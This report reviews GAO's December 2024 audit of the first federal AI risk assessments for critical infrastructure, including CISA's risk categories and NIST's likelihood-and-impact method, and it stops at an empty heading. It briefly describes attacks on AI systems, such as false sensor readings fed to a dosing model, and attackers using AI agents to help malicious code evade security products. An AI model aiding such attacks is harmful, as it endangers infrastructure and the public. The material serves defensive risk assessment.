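# GAO's December 2024 review of the first federal AI risk assessments for critical infrastructure

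## The order to assess AI risks and the agencies that had to carry it out

In December 2024 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*. The report reviews the federal government's first attempt to assess the risks that artificial intelligence poses to power grids, water systems, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Nine agencies had written 17 assessments under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. GAO found that all 17 fell short of a full risk assessment, and it made one recommendation, to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

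The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the legal definition of critical infrastructure to a statute that Congress passed shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The definition covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss "would have a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Since 2013 federal policy has divided this infrastructure into 16 sectors, each led by at least one federal department or agency, officially called a sector risk management agency, or sector agency for short. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), or NSM-22, kept the 16 sectors and assigned them as follows.

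| Sector agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Agriculture with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
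| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

There were 17 assessments for 16 sectors because the elections subsector submitted its own. This subsector is part of the government facilities sector and includes voter registration databases, voting systems and polling places.

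DHS leads or shares the lead in ten of the 16 sectors. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress established in 2018, does this work for most of the ten. CISA also coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure across all the sectors. It therefore issued the form agencies used for their AI risk assessments and, according to GAO's list, was also responsible for nine of the 17 assessments.

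Under NSM-22, which President Biden issued a few months after the first assessments, CISA and the sector agencies are to settle their differences by consensus in a council and take any they cannot settle to the National Security Council. As coordinator, CISA can offer the Treasury or the Department of Energy a method, but the memorandum gives it no power to impose one.

Most of the infrastructure belongs to companies and other non-federal bodies, and the sector agencies do not run it. Each agency serves as its sector's everyday contact in the federal government, offers technical help, and must assess risks to the sector, a duty Congress wrote into law in January 2021. To find out how a sector uses AI, an agency largely has to ask, usually through the sector coordinating council, a self-governed private body that speaks for the sector's owners and operators. When GAO sent the councils a questionnaire,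 17 of 18 answered that their sector agency had sought their views on AI risks, though this does not show how much the councils knew. The arrangement has since weakened. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended the legal framework for confidential talks between government and industry on infrastructure, and that a replacement was under consideration in early 2026.

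GAO was not part of this process. Its head, the Comptroller General, can open an evaluation of any program or activity that the government carries out under existing law, and GAO used that authority for this review. It began the audit in February 2024, within weeks of the agencies' deadline. GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them. It sends a draft to the agencies concerned, publishes their written replies, and addresses the finished report to members of Congress, who have other ways to press an agency to act.

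### What the order required

Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, dealt with AI across the federal government. One paragraph, section 4.3(a)(i), required agencies to assess AI risks to critical infrastructure (Federal Register, 2023). It applied to the heads of the sector agencies and to "the head of each agency with relevant regulatory authority over critical infrastructure." They had 90 days, which GAO counts to January 29, 2024, and had to repeat the work "at least annually thereafter." Every assessment went to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The order only encouraged independent regulatory agencies, which the president controls less directly, to contribute.

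Each agency head had to provide "an assessment of potential risks related to the use of AI" in the sectors involved, including ways that deploying AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. Agency heads had only to "consider ways to mitigate these vulnerabilities." They also had to coordinate with the director of CISA so that cross-sector risks would be considered, meaning risks that one sector can pass to another or that several share. For example, a failure on the electric grid can stop the pumps at a water utility.

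The order's paragraph on AI risk assessments does not define an assessment, set out a method, require an estimate of probability, or provide a scale for comparing one risk with another. A long list of things that might go wrong, with some thoughts on prevention, would arguably have satisfied the wording. Agencies that wanted to know what a good assessment looked like had to find out elsewhere, and most of them turned to CISA.

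The quality of the agencies' January 2024 assessments mattered because they were an early input to a process that could have ended in binding rules for power companies and hospitals. Under the rest of section 4.3(a), the Secretary of Homeland Security had to produce safety and security guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure within 180 days of the order. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, the national security adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget had to coordinate work toward making all or suitable parts of them mandatory. DHS dated its guidelines April 26, 2024, so the second period ran until late December, a few days after GAO published its review.

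The same section of the order set two other requirements that had less to do with the assessments. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions can manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks, and DHS had to set up an advisory board of AI experts from industry, universities and government.

### CISA's template and its three kinds of risk

On November 6, 2023, a week after the order, CISA's National Risk Management Center held a workshop with officials from the sector agencies to discuss cross-sector risks. CISA used the results to write guidance on AI risks and ways to reduce them. In late 2023, partway through the 90 days, it sent the sector agencies that guidance and a template for the assessments.

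The template had sections for the assessment method, the sector's uses of AI, the risks, and strategies for reducing those risks. CISA did not require agencies to use it, but most told GAO that they had followed it. Both the template and the guidance sorted AI risks into three preliminary categories, which differ in the role AI plays and whether anyone intends harm.

In attacks using AI, an adversary uses AI to plan, automate, improve or scale up a physical attack or cyberattack. CISA's guidance gave the example of social engineering, in which attackers trick people into revealing sensitive information about infrastructure or doing something that weakens its security. An attacker might, for instance, use AI to imitate a supervisor's voice on the phone and get a control-room engineer to reveal a password.

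In attacks targeting AI systems, an adversary manipulates the operator's AI so that it damages the infrastructure it supports. For example, if a water utility uses a model to set the dose of a treatment chemical, an intruder who can feed the model false sensor readings may be able to change the dose without controlling the valves directly.

Failures in AI design and implementation are flaws in how people planned, built or ran a system that make it malfunction or behave in unintended ways. They can happen without an adversary. For example, an electric utility that forecasts demand with a model trained only on mild winters could run short of power in a hard freeze.

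CISA's scheme goes somewhat further than the wording of the order. Section 4.3(a)(i) concerns the use of AI in the sectors and singles out the weaknesses that come from deploying it. CISA sensibly included attacks that use AI, which an official working from the order alone might well have left out. Such attacks can threaten a dam whose operator has never bought an AI product, so even a complete inventory of a sector's own AI systems will not reveal every risk that belongs in its assessment.

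At least one agency publicly described more than three categories of risk. The Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) announced a summary report on the benefits and risks of AI in its sector, and *Feds*, from the news site Dark Reading, lists four kinds of risk that the report identifies. Three correspond to CISA's categories. The fourth is compromise of the AI supply chain, which includes the vendors, data and components behind an operator's AI system. CISA's scheme would presumably count deliberate tampering by a supplier as an attack on an AI system. A separate category makes supply chain risk harder to overlook, but anyone comparing the energy sector with another must first reconcile the two lists.

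### What DHS drew from the finished assessments

On the day of the deadline, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that nine agencies had submitted assessments covering every sector. CISA then analyzed them together. It also had assessments from independent regulators, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, so its material was a little broader than the 17 documents GAO later audited. DHS based its April 2024 guidelines on this analysis and existing government policy.

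Much of the guidelines' summary of the assessments covers the benefits of AI. The sector agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses, which CISA sorted into ten categories. GAO gives the number of uses in each category.

| Category of use | What it covers | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Operational awareness | A clearer view of how the infrastructure is running | 22 |
| Performance optimization | Greater efficiency, for instance in supply chains | 22 |
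| Automation of operations | Routine tasks such as data entry | 21 |
| Event detection | Spotting changes, such as an unusual heart rate | 19 |
| Forecasting | Predictions from current and past data | 16 |
| Research and development | New products, services or technologies | 14 |
| Systems planning | Design of new systems, such as computer networks | 14 |
| Customer service automation | Answers to common questions | 10 |
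| Modeling and simulation | Models of real situations, such as road traffic | 7 |
| Physical security | Surveillance and protection of a site | 5 |

These figures count the uses that agencies wrote down, not systems in operation, so they do not measure adoption. Performance optimization shares first place in the table and forecasting is in the upper half, yet in a passage quoted by Industrial Cyber, DHS lists both among the uses with relatively low current adoption, along with modeling and simulation. DHS attributes the low adoption to less certain outputs or more complex logic. The table probably ranks these uses higher because the assessments mixed present uses with future ones. One assessment, for example, described AI that already supported decisions and infrastructure safety, then added surveillance and infrastructure monitoring as uses that might come later.

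The agencies largely agreed that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated, and that its use in more complex operations would come later. The most common uses involved predictive AI, which estimates an outcome from data. DHS noted that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, might change this in later assessments. Most of the assessments described AI adoption as rising. These findings date from January 2024 and reflect the views of federal agencies, not a survey of what operators had installed.

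The guidelines cover the dangers more briefly and only in general terms. The agencies consistently expected adversaries to use AI to extend their existing cyber methods. To reduce the risks, they proposed long-established practices such as incident response planning, staff training and checks on technology suppliers. They also proposed measures specific to AI: validating datasets and models, having people monitor automated processes, and adopting policies on how staff may use AI.

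DHS arranged its advice for owners and operators under the four functions of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. Govern means building an organization that takes responsibility for AI risk. Map means understanding the setting in which a particular system operates and the risks that come with it. This differs from the mapping that GAO looked for in the agencies' assessments, which meant stating which risk each mitigation strategy is meant to reduce. For Measure, DHS advised operators to find repeatable methods and metrics for tracking AI risks. Manage means using those measurements to decide which risks to deal with first, and putting controls in place. GAO later found that the sector agencies had not yet measured the risks in their own assessments.

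## How GAO judged the 17 assessments and what it found

Executive Order 14110 did not define a risk assessment, so GAO assembled a standard for judging the agencies' work from existing federal documents: the order, NSM-22, two DHS publications on managing infrastructure risk, three publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and an AI accountability framework that GAO issued in 2021. GAO used these documents to derive six activities that it considered the foundation of an AI risk assessment for infrastructure. An agency had to document its method, identify how its sector uses AI, identify potential risks, evaluate the level of risk, identify mitigation strategies, and map those strategies to the risks.

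GAO does not match each activity to a document, but the wording makes the main sources plain. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from 2012, breaks risk down into factors, and GAO's definitions of four of them follow it closely:

- A threat is a circumstance or event that could harm an organization, individuals or the nation.
- A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, for instance in an information system, its security procedures or its internal controls.
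- Likelihood of occurrence is the probability that a given threat can exploit a given vulnerability.
- Level of impact is the amount of harm to expect if the event happens.

For the water utility that uses a model to set the dose of a treatment chemical, the threat might be an intruder who wants to feed the model false sensor readings, and the vulnerability might be an unprotected connection to the sensors. The likelihood is the chance that the intruder can get in that way, and the impact is the harm to people who drink the water.

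The definition of level of risk comes from a newer source, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework. It describes risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and GAO uses almost the same words. Both NIST texts were available before the president signed the order, so an agency looking for a definition in late 2023 could have found one. NSM-22 came out three months after the agencies' deadline, but none of the six activities seems to depend on it.

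GAO took its definition of impact from NIST's 2012 guide, which was written for information security, and the definition fits AI poorly. It describes impact as the harm that follows when someone discloses, changes or destroys information without authority, or when information or a system becomes unavailable. This suits an attack on an AI system, but not an electric utility's demand forecast that fails in a hard freeze, when nobody has tampered with anything and the system is still running. GAO found that most assessments did identify levels of impact, so its auditors probably interpreted the definition broadly.

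GAO then checked the six activities with its own experts and outside experts, and DHS is the only outside body it names. Consulting DHS made it harder for the department to reject the standard later. But DHS also had a stake in the result, because the template came from CISA, which is part of DHS.

### The scoring rule and the other evidence

GAO compared each assessment with each activity, making 102 judgments in all. An assessment "fully addressed" an activity if it contained all of its elements, "partially addressed" it if it contained at least one but not all, and did "not address" it if it contained none.

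In interviews, officials from nearly all the sector agencies told GAO that they had asked their sector coordinating councils for input, which matches what 17 of the 18 councils answered in the questionnaire. This consultation did not count toward the scores because none of the six activities requires an agency to talk to owners and operators.

GAO conducted the audit from February to December 2024 under the government's auditing standards, which require enough evidence to support the findings. In November it sent a draft to all nine agencies. The Department of Defense agreed with the report, three agencies had no comments, and four sent only technical comments, which GAO did not publish. DHS sent technical comments and a letter accepting the recommendation. GAO printed two letters, from DHS and Defense, and neither disputes a score.

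### Results by activity

| Activity | What the assessment had to document | Fully | Partially | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | Purpose, scope, sources, analytical approach, and any constraints or assumptions | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify AI uses | Actual or potential uses of AI relevant to the sector's infrastructure | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks | Threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood of occurrence and level of impact | 0 | 16 | 1 |
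| Evaluate the level of risk | A measure that combines likelihood of occurrence with level of impact | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify mitigation strategies | Strategies for reducing the risks | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Map strategies to risks | Which risks the strategies should reduce | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| All judgments | | 48 | 25 | 29 |

Fewer than half of GAO's judgments were "fully". Of the 54 below "fully", 51 were for identifying risks, evaluating their level, or mapping precautions to them, and only three were for the other three activities. Most agencies could explain their methods, where their sectors used AI, and what precautions were available, but they did not show which risks were most serious or which precautions addressed each risk.

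The three weak activities overlap, so the table makes the number of separate problems look somewhat larger than it was. Likelihood of occurrence is one of the four factors of a potential risk and also one of the two components of the level of risk, so an assessment that left it out missed full marks on both activities.

The assessments that satisfied GAO on method stated their purpose, which could be as simple as responding to the executive order. They also described an analytical approach, such as a literature review combined with stakeholder consultation, and named their sources, among them CISA's guidance on AI risk categories. One of the two weaker assessments stated its purpose, scope and approach but left out its sources and constraints. Without the sources, a reader cannot tell whether a claim about the sector came from operators, published research or the agency's own staff.

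Identifying uses of AI was the easiest activity to satisfy, because potential uses counted as well as actual ones. An agency did not have to say how many operators used a system or how much they relied on it.

**Potential risks.** Most assessments identified threats, vulnerabilities and levels of impact, but only one identified likelihoods. GAO gave no assessment full marks for this activity, so that one must have lacked at least one of the other three factors, though GAO does not say which. If it lacked impact, the agency could not work out a level of risk; otherwise, the agency had both likelihood and impact but never combined them.

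**Level of risk.** No assessment offered a measure that covered both how severe the harm would be and how likely it was. In GAO's podcast *Artificial Intelligence Could Improve Critical Infrastructure Services, But It Comes with Risks* (2024), Dave Hinchman, who directed the audit, phrases the two questions as "how bad is it going to be and what's the likelihood of that?"

GAO scored the assessments more strictly here than its general rule would suggest. It rated all 17 "not addressed" rather than "partially", even though most had stated levels of impact, which is half of what the measure needs. GAO evidently treated the combined measure as something an assessment either has or lacks. Levels of impact alone would not let DHS compare a minor harm that is likely with a disaster that is unlikely.

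The lack of a risk level in an assessment does not show that the risk is large or small. NIST makes the same point about AI systems whose risks an organization cannot properly measure.

**Mitigation strategies.** GAO credited one assessment for proposing testing and validation of AI systems, backup or fail-safe systems, and a kill switch in case someone compromises the AI. Another proposed using risk management models suited to AI and tracking the sources of the data that feed AI models to detect tampering. These measures are sensible, but the rule did not require an agency to show that operators could afford them or that they would work in a plant that must run day and night.

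**Mapping.** One assessment described risks from using AI to configure, test and run physical and virtual networks, then mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable without saying what they were. Another listed strategies for dealing with attacks using AI in general but did not connect any of them to a specific risk. An operator could not learn from either assessment which strategy to use for a particular risk.

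GAO gives two slightly different explanations for the poor results on mapping. In the report's summary, it writes that no agency fully mapped its strategies because nobody had evaluated the level of risk, but in the body it calls the missing evaluation only "a contributing factor". The second explanation is more convincing, because an agency can say which risk a strategy is meant to reduce without estimating the level of that risk. For example, the water utility can list a second, independent sensor as its strategy for false sensor readings before anyone has estimated how probable an intrusion is. It does need to know the level of risk to decide whether the sensor is worth the money or whether to address another risk first.

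### Results by sector

GAO also published a total for each assessment. The 17 assessments fall into five patterns.

| Fully | Partially | Not addressed | Assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Communications; elections subsector; emergency services; energy; healthcare and public health; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Chemical; commercial facilities; critical manufacturing; dams; defense industrial base; food and agriculture; information technology; transportation systems |
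| 2 | 3 | 1 | Water and wastewater systems |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Financial services |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | Government services and facilities |

None of the 17 assessments fully addressed more than three of the six activities. Fourteen assessments fully addressed three activities, and the other three assessments fully addressed two. The government facilities assessment, for which the General Services Administration and DHS's Federal Protective Service shared responsibility, had the most gaps and did not address four activities at all.

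Below that extreme, the totals do not support a ranking. The water assessment fully met fewer activities than the chemical assessment, but it also left fewer completely unaddressed, so which is better depends on how much a half-finished analysis is worth.

The nine assessments led by CISA each fully met three activities, as did five of the eight from other agencies. CISA had written the template, but its own assessments scored no higher than most of the others. The template had no place for likelihoods, levels of risk or mapping, so even an agency that completed it carefully would have fallen short on those points. The 17 assessments are weaker evidence than 17 separate attempts would be, because more than half came from a single agency and most of the rest followed the same form.

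GAO did not name the sectors behind its specific findings because the information in the assessments is potentially sensitive. This caution is reasonable, since an attacker could use a list of the dangers that a named sector has not examined. But it also makes the report less useful to the people who run the infrastructure. A water utility manager, for example, can see how many activities the sector's assessment fully met, but not which threats the assessment describes or which remedies it proposes.

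### Limits of the method

GAO checked whether each element was present, not whether it was correct. An assessment could have received credit for listing the wrong threats or proposing remedies that do not work. An agency could presumably have passed the level-of-risk test by rating every likelihood, impact and overall risk as medium. A high score would therefore have been weak evidence that an assessment was good. The low scores are stronger evidence of flaws, because an assessment that leaves out likelihoods has not estimated them soundly.

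The categories are also coarse. "Partially" covers both an assessment that identified three of the four risk factors and one that identified only one. The totals count each activity equally, although omitting a list of sources is a smaller fault than omitting the level of risk, so 48 "fully" judgments out of 102 do not amount to a grade of 47 percent.

NIST's 2012 guide gives GAO stronger grounds for demanding likelihood and impact than for demanding every item on its list for describing methods. NIST wrote the guide for federal information systems and only encourages private organizations to consider it. The guide sets "no specific requirements" for the formality, rigor or detail of an assessment, and NIST lets organizations choose their methods and the format of their results. An agency could therefore object, with some justification, that GAO's list turned optional advice into a checklist.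 That objection is much weaker for likelihood and impact, because NIST describes the end result of an assessment as a determination of risk, which it says is typically a function of those two things. An agency may express them in numbers or in words like "low" and "high", but if it does neither, it has not reached that result.

GAO judged the documents, which may not contain everything an agency knew. An agency that had good estimates of likelihood but left them out because the template had no space for them would have scored the same as one that had never considered likelihood.

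Outsiders cannot check these judgments because the assessments are not public. They have GAO's totals and the few anonymous examples it described. The Department of Energy announced a summary of its findings on AI in the energy sector, but a summary is not enough to rescore the full assessment.

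## Why the level of risk was missing and how to work it out

GAO attributes the gaps in the assessments to a 90-day deadline, a fast-changing technology that had produced little data, and a template with no place for likelihoods, levels of risk or mapping. The template best explains why all 17 assessments lacked a level of risk.

The agencies called the deadline a significant challenge, and they had less than 90 days to work with the template. GAO dates the template to November 2023 in one passage and to December in another. If CISA sent it in December, the agencies had under two months to complete it. Haste would normally cause different omissions in different documents, though it can explain thin research. The agencies found time to list uses of AI and precautions, and most stated levels of impact. Rating the likelihood of risks they had already described would have been a fairly small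 addition. The deadline may have caused more problems at CISA, which had to write the template within weeks.

Most agencies also said that they had trouble identifying uses of AI, because the uses changed quickly and data on them were scarce. CISA officials told GAO that they had therefore focused on identifying uses and the risk information relevant to each, and that historical data might remain limited. This explanation is stronger, since a better template would not have produced any data. But most agencies supplied levels of impact, which also rest partly on judgment, and one assessment even identified likelihoods. Scarce data make an estimate less certain, which an agency can acknowledge in writing, but they do not explain why nearly every agency left the estimate out.

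The template fits the pattern of scores much better, because nearly all the shortfalls concerned the three things it omitted. The eight assessments that CISA did not lead also lacked a level of risk. The agencies share some of the blame, because they could have added to the form, as they did in the seven assessments that partly mapped their strategies. Still, officials in a hurry tend to fill in a form as given. GAO also had a practical reason to direct its recommendation at the template, because DHS could change it, whereas the president's order had fixed the deadline.

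### The NIST method

NIST's 2012 guide, one of the documents behind GAO's standard, contains a procedure that the agencies could have used. It starts from one specific event, such as an intruder feeding false sensor readings to a water utility's dosing model. The assessor then works through five steps:

1. Rate how likely the event is to start. For an attack, this depends on the adversary's capability, intent and interest in the target. For an error or accident, the assessor can use its frequency.
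2. Rate how likely the event is to cause harm once it has started, given the weaknesses and safeguards already in place.
3. Combine those two ratings into an overall likelihood.
4. Rate the impact.
5. Combine overall likelihood with impact to get the level of risk.

All the ratings use the same five words.

| Rating | Likelihood in words | Frequency of an error or accident | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
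| Very high | Almost certain | More than 100 times a year | Several severe or catastrophic effects |
| High | Highly likely | 10 to 100 times a year | One severe or catastrophic effect, such as deaths or the loss of a primary function |
| Moderate | Somewhat likely | 1 to 10 times a year | A serious effect, such as a primary function that works much less well |
| Low | Unlikely | Less than once a year, but more than once in 10 years | A limited effect, such as minor damage or minor injuries |
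| Very low | Highly unlikely | Less than once in 10 years | A negligible effect |

GAO's definition of likelihood roughly matches step 2, while NIST's overall likelihood also accounts for whether anyone will try. For step 3, the assessor finds the step 1 rating in the left-hand column and the step 2 rating along the top.

| Likelihood that the event starts | Harm: very high | Harm: high | Harm: moderate | Harm: low | Harm: very low |
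|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | Very high | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | Very low |
| Very low | Low | Low | Low | Very low | Very low |

Step 5 works the same way, with overall likelihood on the left and impact along the top.

| Overall likelihood | Impact: very high | Impact: high | Impact: moderate | Impact: low | Impact: very low |
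|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| High | Very high | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Low | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | Very low |
| Very low | Low | Low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

The level of risk never exceeds the level of impact, so a minor nuisance that happens every day stays at Low. NIST offers these scales as a starting point that organizations can adapt. The scales also have numbers from 0 to 100, with Moderate covering 21 to 79. Assessors assign these scores, which are not statistical probabilities, using the available evidence, experience and expert judgment, so the method does not depend on a long record of past incidents.

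A sector agency also has to decide whether to rate how often an accident happens at one organization or across the whole sector. An accident that happens at a given utility once in 50 years has a Very low frequency for that utility. Across 250 similar utilities, it would happen about five times a year, which is Moderate. Both ratings are correct, so the assessment has to state which one it uses.

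### A worked example

This example uses an invented water utility with two AI models. One sets the dose of a treatment chemical, and the event to assess is an intruder feeding it false sensor readings. The other forecasts demand and schedules the pumps, and the event to assess is a forecast bad enough to leave the storage tanks low. The starting ratings are also invented, but they are combined using NIST's tables.

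| Step | Dosing model: false sensor readings | Pump model: bad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Event starts | Low | High |
| 2. Event causes harm | Low | High |
| 3. Overall likelihood | Low | High |
| 4. Impact | High | Moderate |
| 5. Level of risk | Low | Moderate |

The assessors consider an attack on the dosing model unlikely because they see no sign that anyone is targeting the utility. They also think an attack would be unlikely to cause harm, since a technician tests the treated water by hand several times a day. If an attack did cause harm, residents could suffer life-threatening injuries, so the impact is High. The pump model makes a bad forecast about 20 times a year, which usually leaves part of the town with weak water pressure. The utility can still supply water, though much less well, so the impact is Moderate.

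A manager who saw only the impact ratings would deal with the dosing model first, even though the pumps come first once likelihood is included. Most of the real assessments rated impact but not likelihood.

Next, the utility maps a mitigation strategy to each event and rates the event again. For the pumps, it keeps a larger reserve of water in the tanks, so that a bad forecast is highly unlikely to affect anyone. The likelihood of harm falls from High to Very low, overall likelihood falls from High to Low, and the level of risk falls from Moderate to Low. The utility can tell that the reserve reduced the level of risk only because it had worked out the level beforehand. A smaller reserve that lowered the likelihood of harm only to Low would leave the level of risk at Moderate.

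The utility adds a second, independent sensor for the dosing model. The likelihood of harm and the overall likelihood both fall from Low to Very low, but the level of risk stays at Low. The sensor may still be worth buying. Five levels are too few to show every improvement, so an assessment should give both the level of risk and the ratings behind it.

The ranking also depends on the impact rating. If the assessors thought an overdose could have several severe effects at once, they would rate its impact Very high and its level of risk Moderate, the same as the pumps. For tied risks, NIST suggests considering immediate and future harm, the total cost if the event recurs, and whether one event would set off others. An overdose that forced the utility to shut off the town's water could also disrupt the local hospital, which would be a reason to deal with it first.

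### Estimating likelihood with little data and adaptive attackers

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress requested, makes a stronger version of CISA's point about scarce data. Flood analysts can use decades of river records and compare their predictions with what happened, but terrorism analysts have few events to count, and their adversaries react to defenses. If a utility guards its dosing model well, an intruder may attack the pumps instead, so protecting one part of the system changes the likelihood of an attack on another. The council's committee therefore rejected multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to calculate terrorism risk. Outside natural disasters, it found no DHS method that was yet adequate to support decisions.

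That conclusion is from 2010 and mostly concerns terrorism, but its reasoning also applies to attacks that use or target AI. It applies much less to failures in AI design and implementation, because nobody is trying to make the utility's pump model fail and the utility can count the model's bad forecasts.

The committee still recommended that DHS explore models for estimating likelihood, such as those that represent the moves of attacker and defender or revise their probabilities as new evidence arrives. Where historical data were missing, it suggested using scenarios, expert estimates and red teams, which are groups of experts who try to defeat the protections. It was wary of the results because experts rely on subjective assumptions when they judge something they have never observed. It said DHS should record those assumptions and any dissent.

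The committee also objected to false precision. In one DHS illustration, a security index for downtown Chicago rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after protective measures, and DHS presented this as a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability. The National Research Council pointed out that if the two figures were accurate only to within 20 percent, the first could actually be the higher one. It added that even in mature fields, risk estimates are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more.

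An honest estimate will therefore often be a range. Suppose the invented utility's experts disagree about the dosing attack. Some rate the likelihood of an attempt as Low and others as High, and their ratings for harm run from Low to Moderate. With either harm rating, the level of risk is Low if the likelihood is Low and Moderate if the likelihood is High. The utility can report a range of Low to Moderate, and it can narrow that range by settling how likely an attempt is.

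Grids like the NIST tables can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyzed the mathematics of these grids and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10 percent.

NIST's tables can easily rate the larger of two risks lower. Suppose one failure costs a utility $9 million every 11 years and another costs it $2 million every nine years. The utility rates the first as High impact and the second as Moderate, and both are almost certain to do harm when they occur. The tables then rate the risk from the $9 million failure as Low and the risk from the $2 million failure as Moderate, although their average costs are about $820,000 and $220,000 a year.

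According to Cox, grids can do worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that common events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The two events in the worked example fit this pattern, so their ranking may be unreliable. Cox advises using grids cautiously and explaining the judgments behind them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) favors quantitative methods built on attack trees, which lay out the steps an attacker could take. These methods avoid the grid's faults but need numbers that the agencies mostly lacked in January 2024. A reasonable compromise is to sort risks with the grid and compare expected losses wherever operators have the figures, as they might for pump failures.

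Agencies would have more evidence today. GAO's technology assessment *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) describes a February 2026 attack by someone with little skill. The attacker used several commercial generative AI services in a widespread campaign, reportedly breaking into devices with stolen credentials where passwords were weak and users needed no second proof of identity. In a June case, attackers had AI agents test malicious code against security products to find ways to escape detection. NIST has assessors consider an attacker's capability, among other factors, when they rate the likelihood of an attempt, so the February attack is a reason to raise that rating for attacks that once required more expertise. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reports that cyberattacks on the water sector have increased several-fold in recent years, though that covers attacks of every kind.

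None of this gives a rate for attacks on AI systems such as the dosing model. GAO also reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defense, and several of its experts named insufficient data sharing as a key problem. So CISA's complaint still holds in part, nearly three years after the first assessments. But even when an assessment leaves out likelihood, a manager with money for only one precaution still has to guess whether to spend it on the dosing model or the pumps, and nobody can check that guess unless it is written down.

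Even with 17 sets of risk levels, DHS could also have compared sectors only to a limited extent. The National Research Council advised DHS not to combine widely different risks on one scale because the result would probably mislead. A High rating in the water sector may describe very different harms from a High rating in financial services. Levels are most useful for setting priorities within a sector, and anyone comparing sectors also needs the descriptions of harm.

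### What the August 2024 template repaired

CISA began revising its approach during GAO's review. In May 2024 it briefed the sector agencies on preliminary requirements for the next round of assessments, and in July it held two workshops on risk categories and mitigations. In August it sent all the agencies new guidance and a new template. GAO judged that these addressed most of the gaps.

The new template covered specific threats, vulnerabilities, consequences and possible mitigations, as well as consequences for the sector and risks that cross sectors. It also provided for mapping mitigation strategies to specific uses of AI and including a quantitative element, such as percentages or rankings.

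Mapping a strategy to a use is an improvement, but one use can carry several risks. An intruder could feed the dosing model false readings, or the model could have learned from bad data. A second sensor helps only with false readings, so an entry that pairs it with "chemical dosing" leaves out which risk the sensor addresses, and an operator needs to know that. GAO does not list mapping among the remaining gaps, so it presumably considered the change sufficient.

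GAO found that the template still did not fully cover likelihood of occurrence and level of risk. This is odd because the template invited percentages, and GAO does not explain it. The template probably allowed numbers without specifying what they should measure. A percentage might be the probability of an attack or the share of operators who use a system. A ranking might rest on impact alone, which would put the dosing model ahead of the pumps. An agency might also take a score of 50 from NIST's Moderate band and write "50 percent", even though nobody had estimated that probability. NIST's guide already had a likelihood scale, an impact scale and a rule for combining them, which would have prevented these problems.

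In November 2024 DHS published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, developed with its advisory board of AI experts. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* describes it as a set of voluntary responsibilities for cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. CISA officials told GAO that the framework addresses level of impact but not likelihood. An agency therefore could not have used it to supply what the template was missing.

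CISA also planned a workshop that month for the sectors it leads, and new guidance to address some of the remaining gaps. It did not say whether the agencies that lead other sectors, such as energy, water and financial services, would receive the guidance. GAO therefore recommended that DHS complete the guidance and template and share the updates with every sector agency.

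## What became of the recommendation after the order was revoked

In its one recommendation, GAO asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to "expeditiously update" the guidance and template for AI risk assessments so that they cover the missing activities, including identifying potential risks and evaluating the level of risk, and to make sure all the sector agencies receive the updates. DHS agreed and promised more guidance on both activities. GAO wanted this done quickly because the second round of assessments was due in January 2025, about six weeks after it published its report.

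DHS planned to finish correcting its guidance by March 31, 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due. Even if the order had stood, agencies would have had to write those assessments with the incomplete August 2024 template. The first round to benefit from a fully corrected template would have been the one due in January 2026.

### The revocation and the pause of NSM-22

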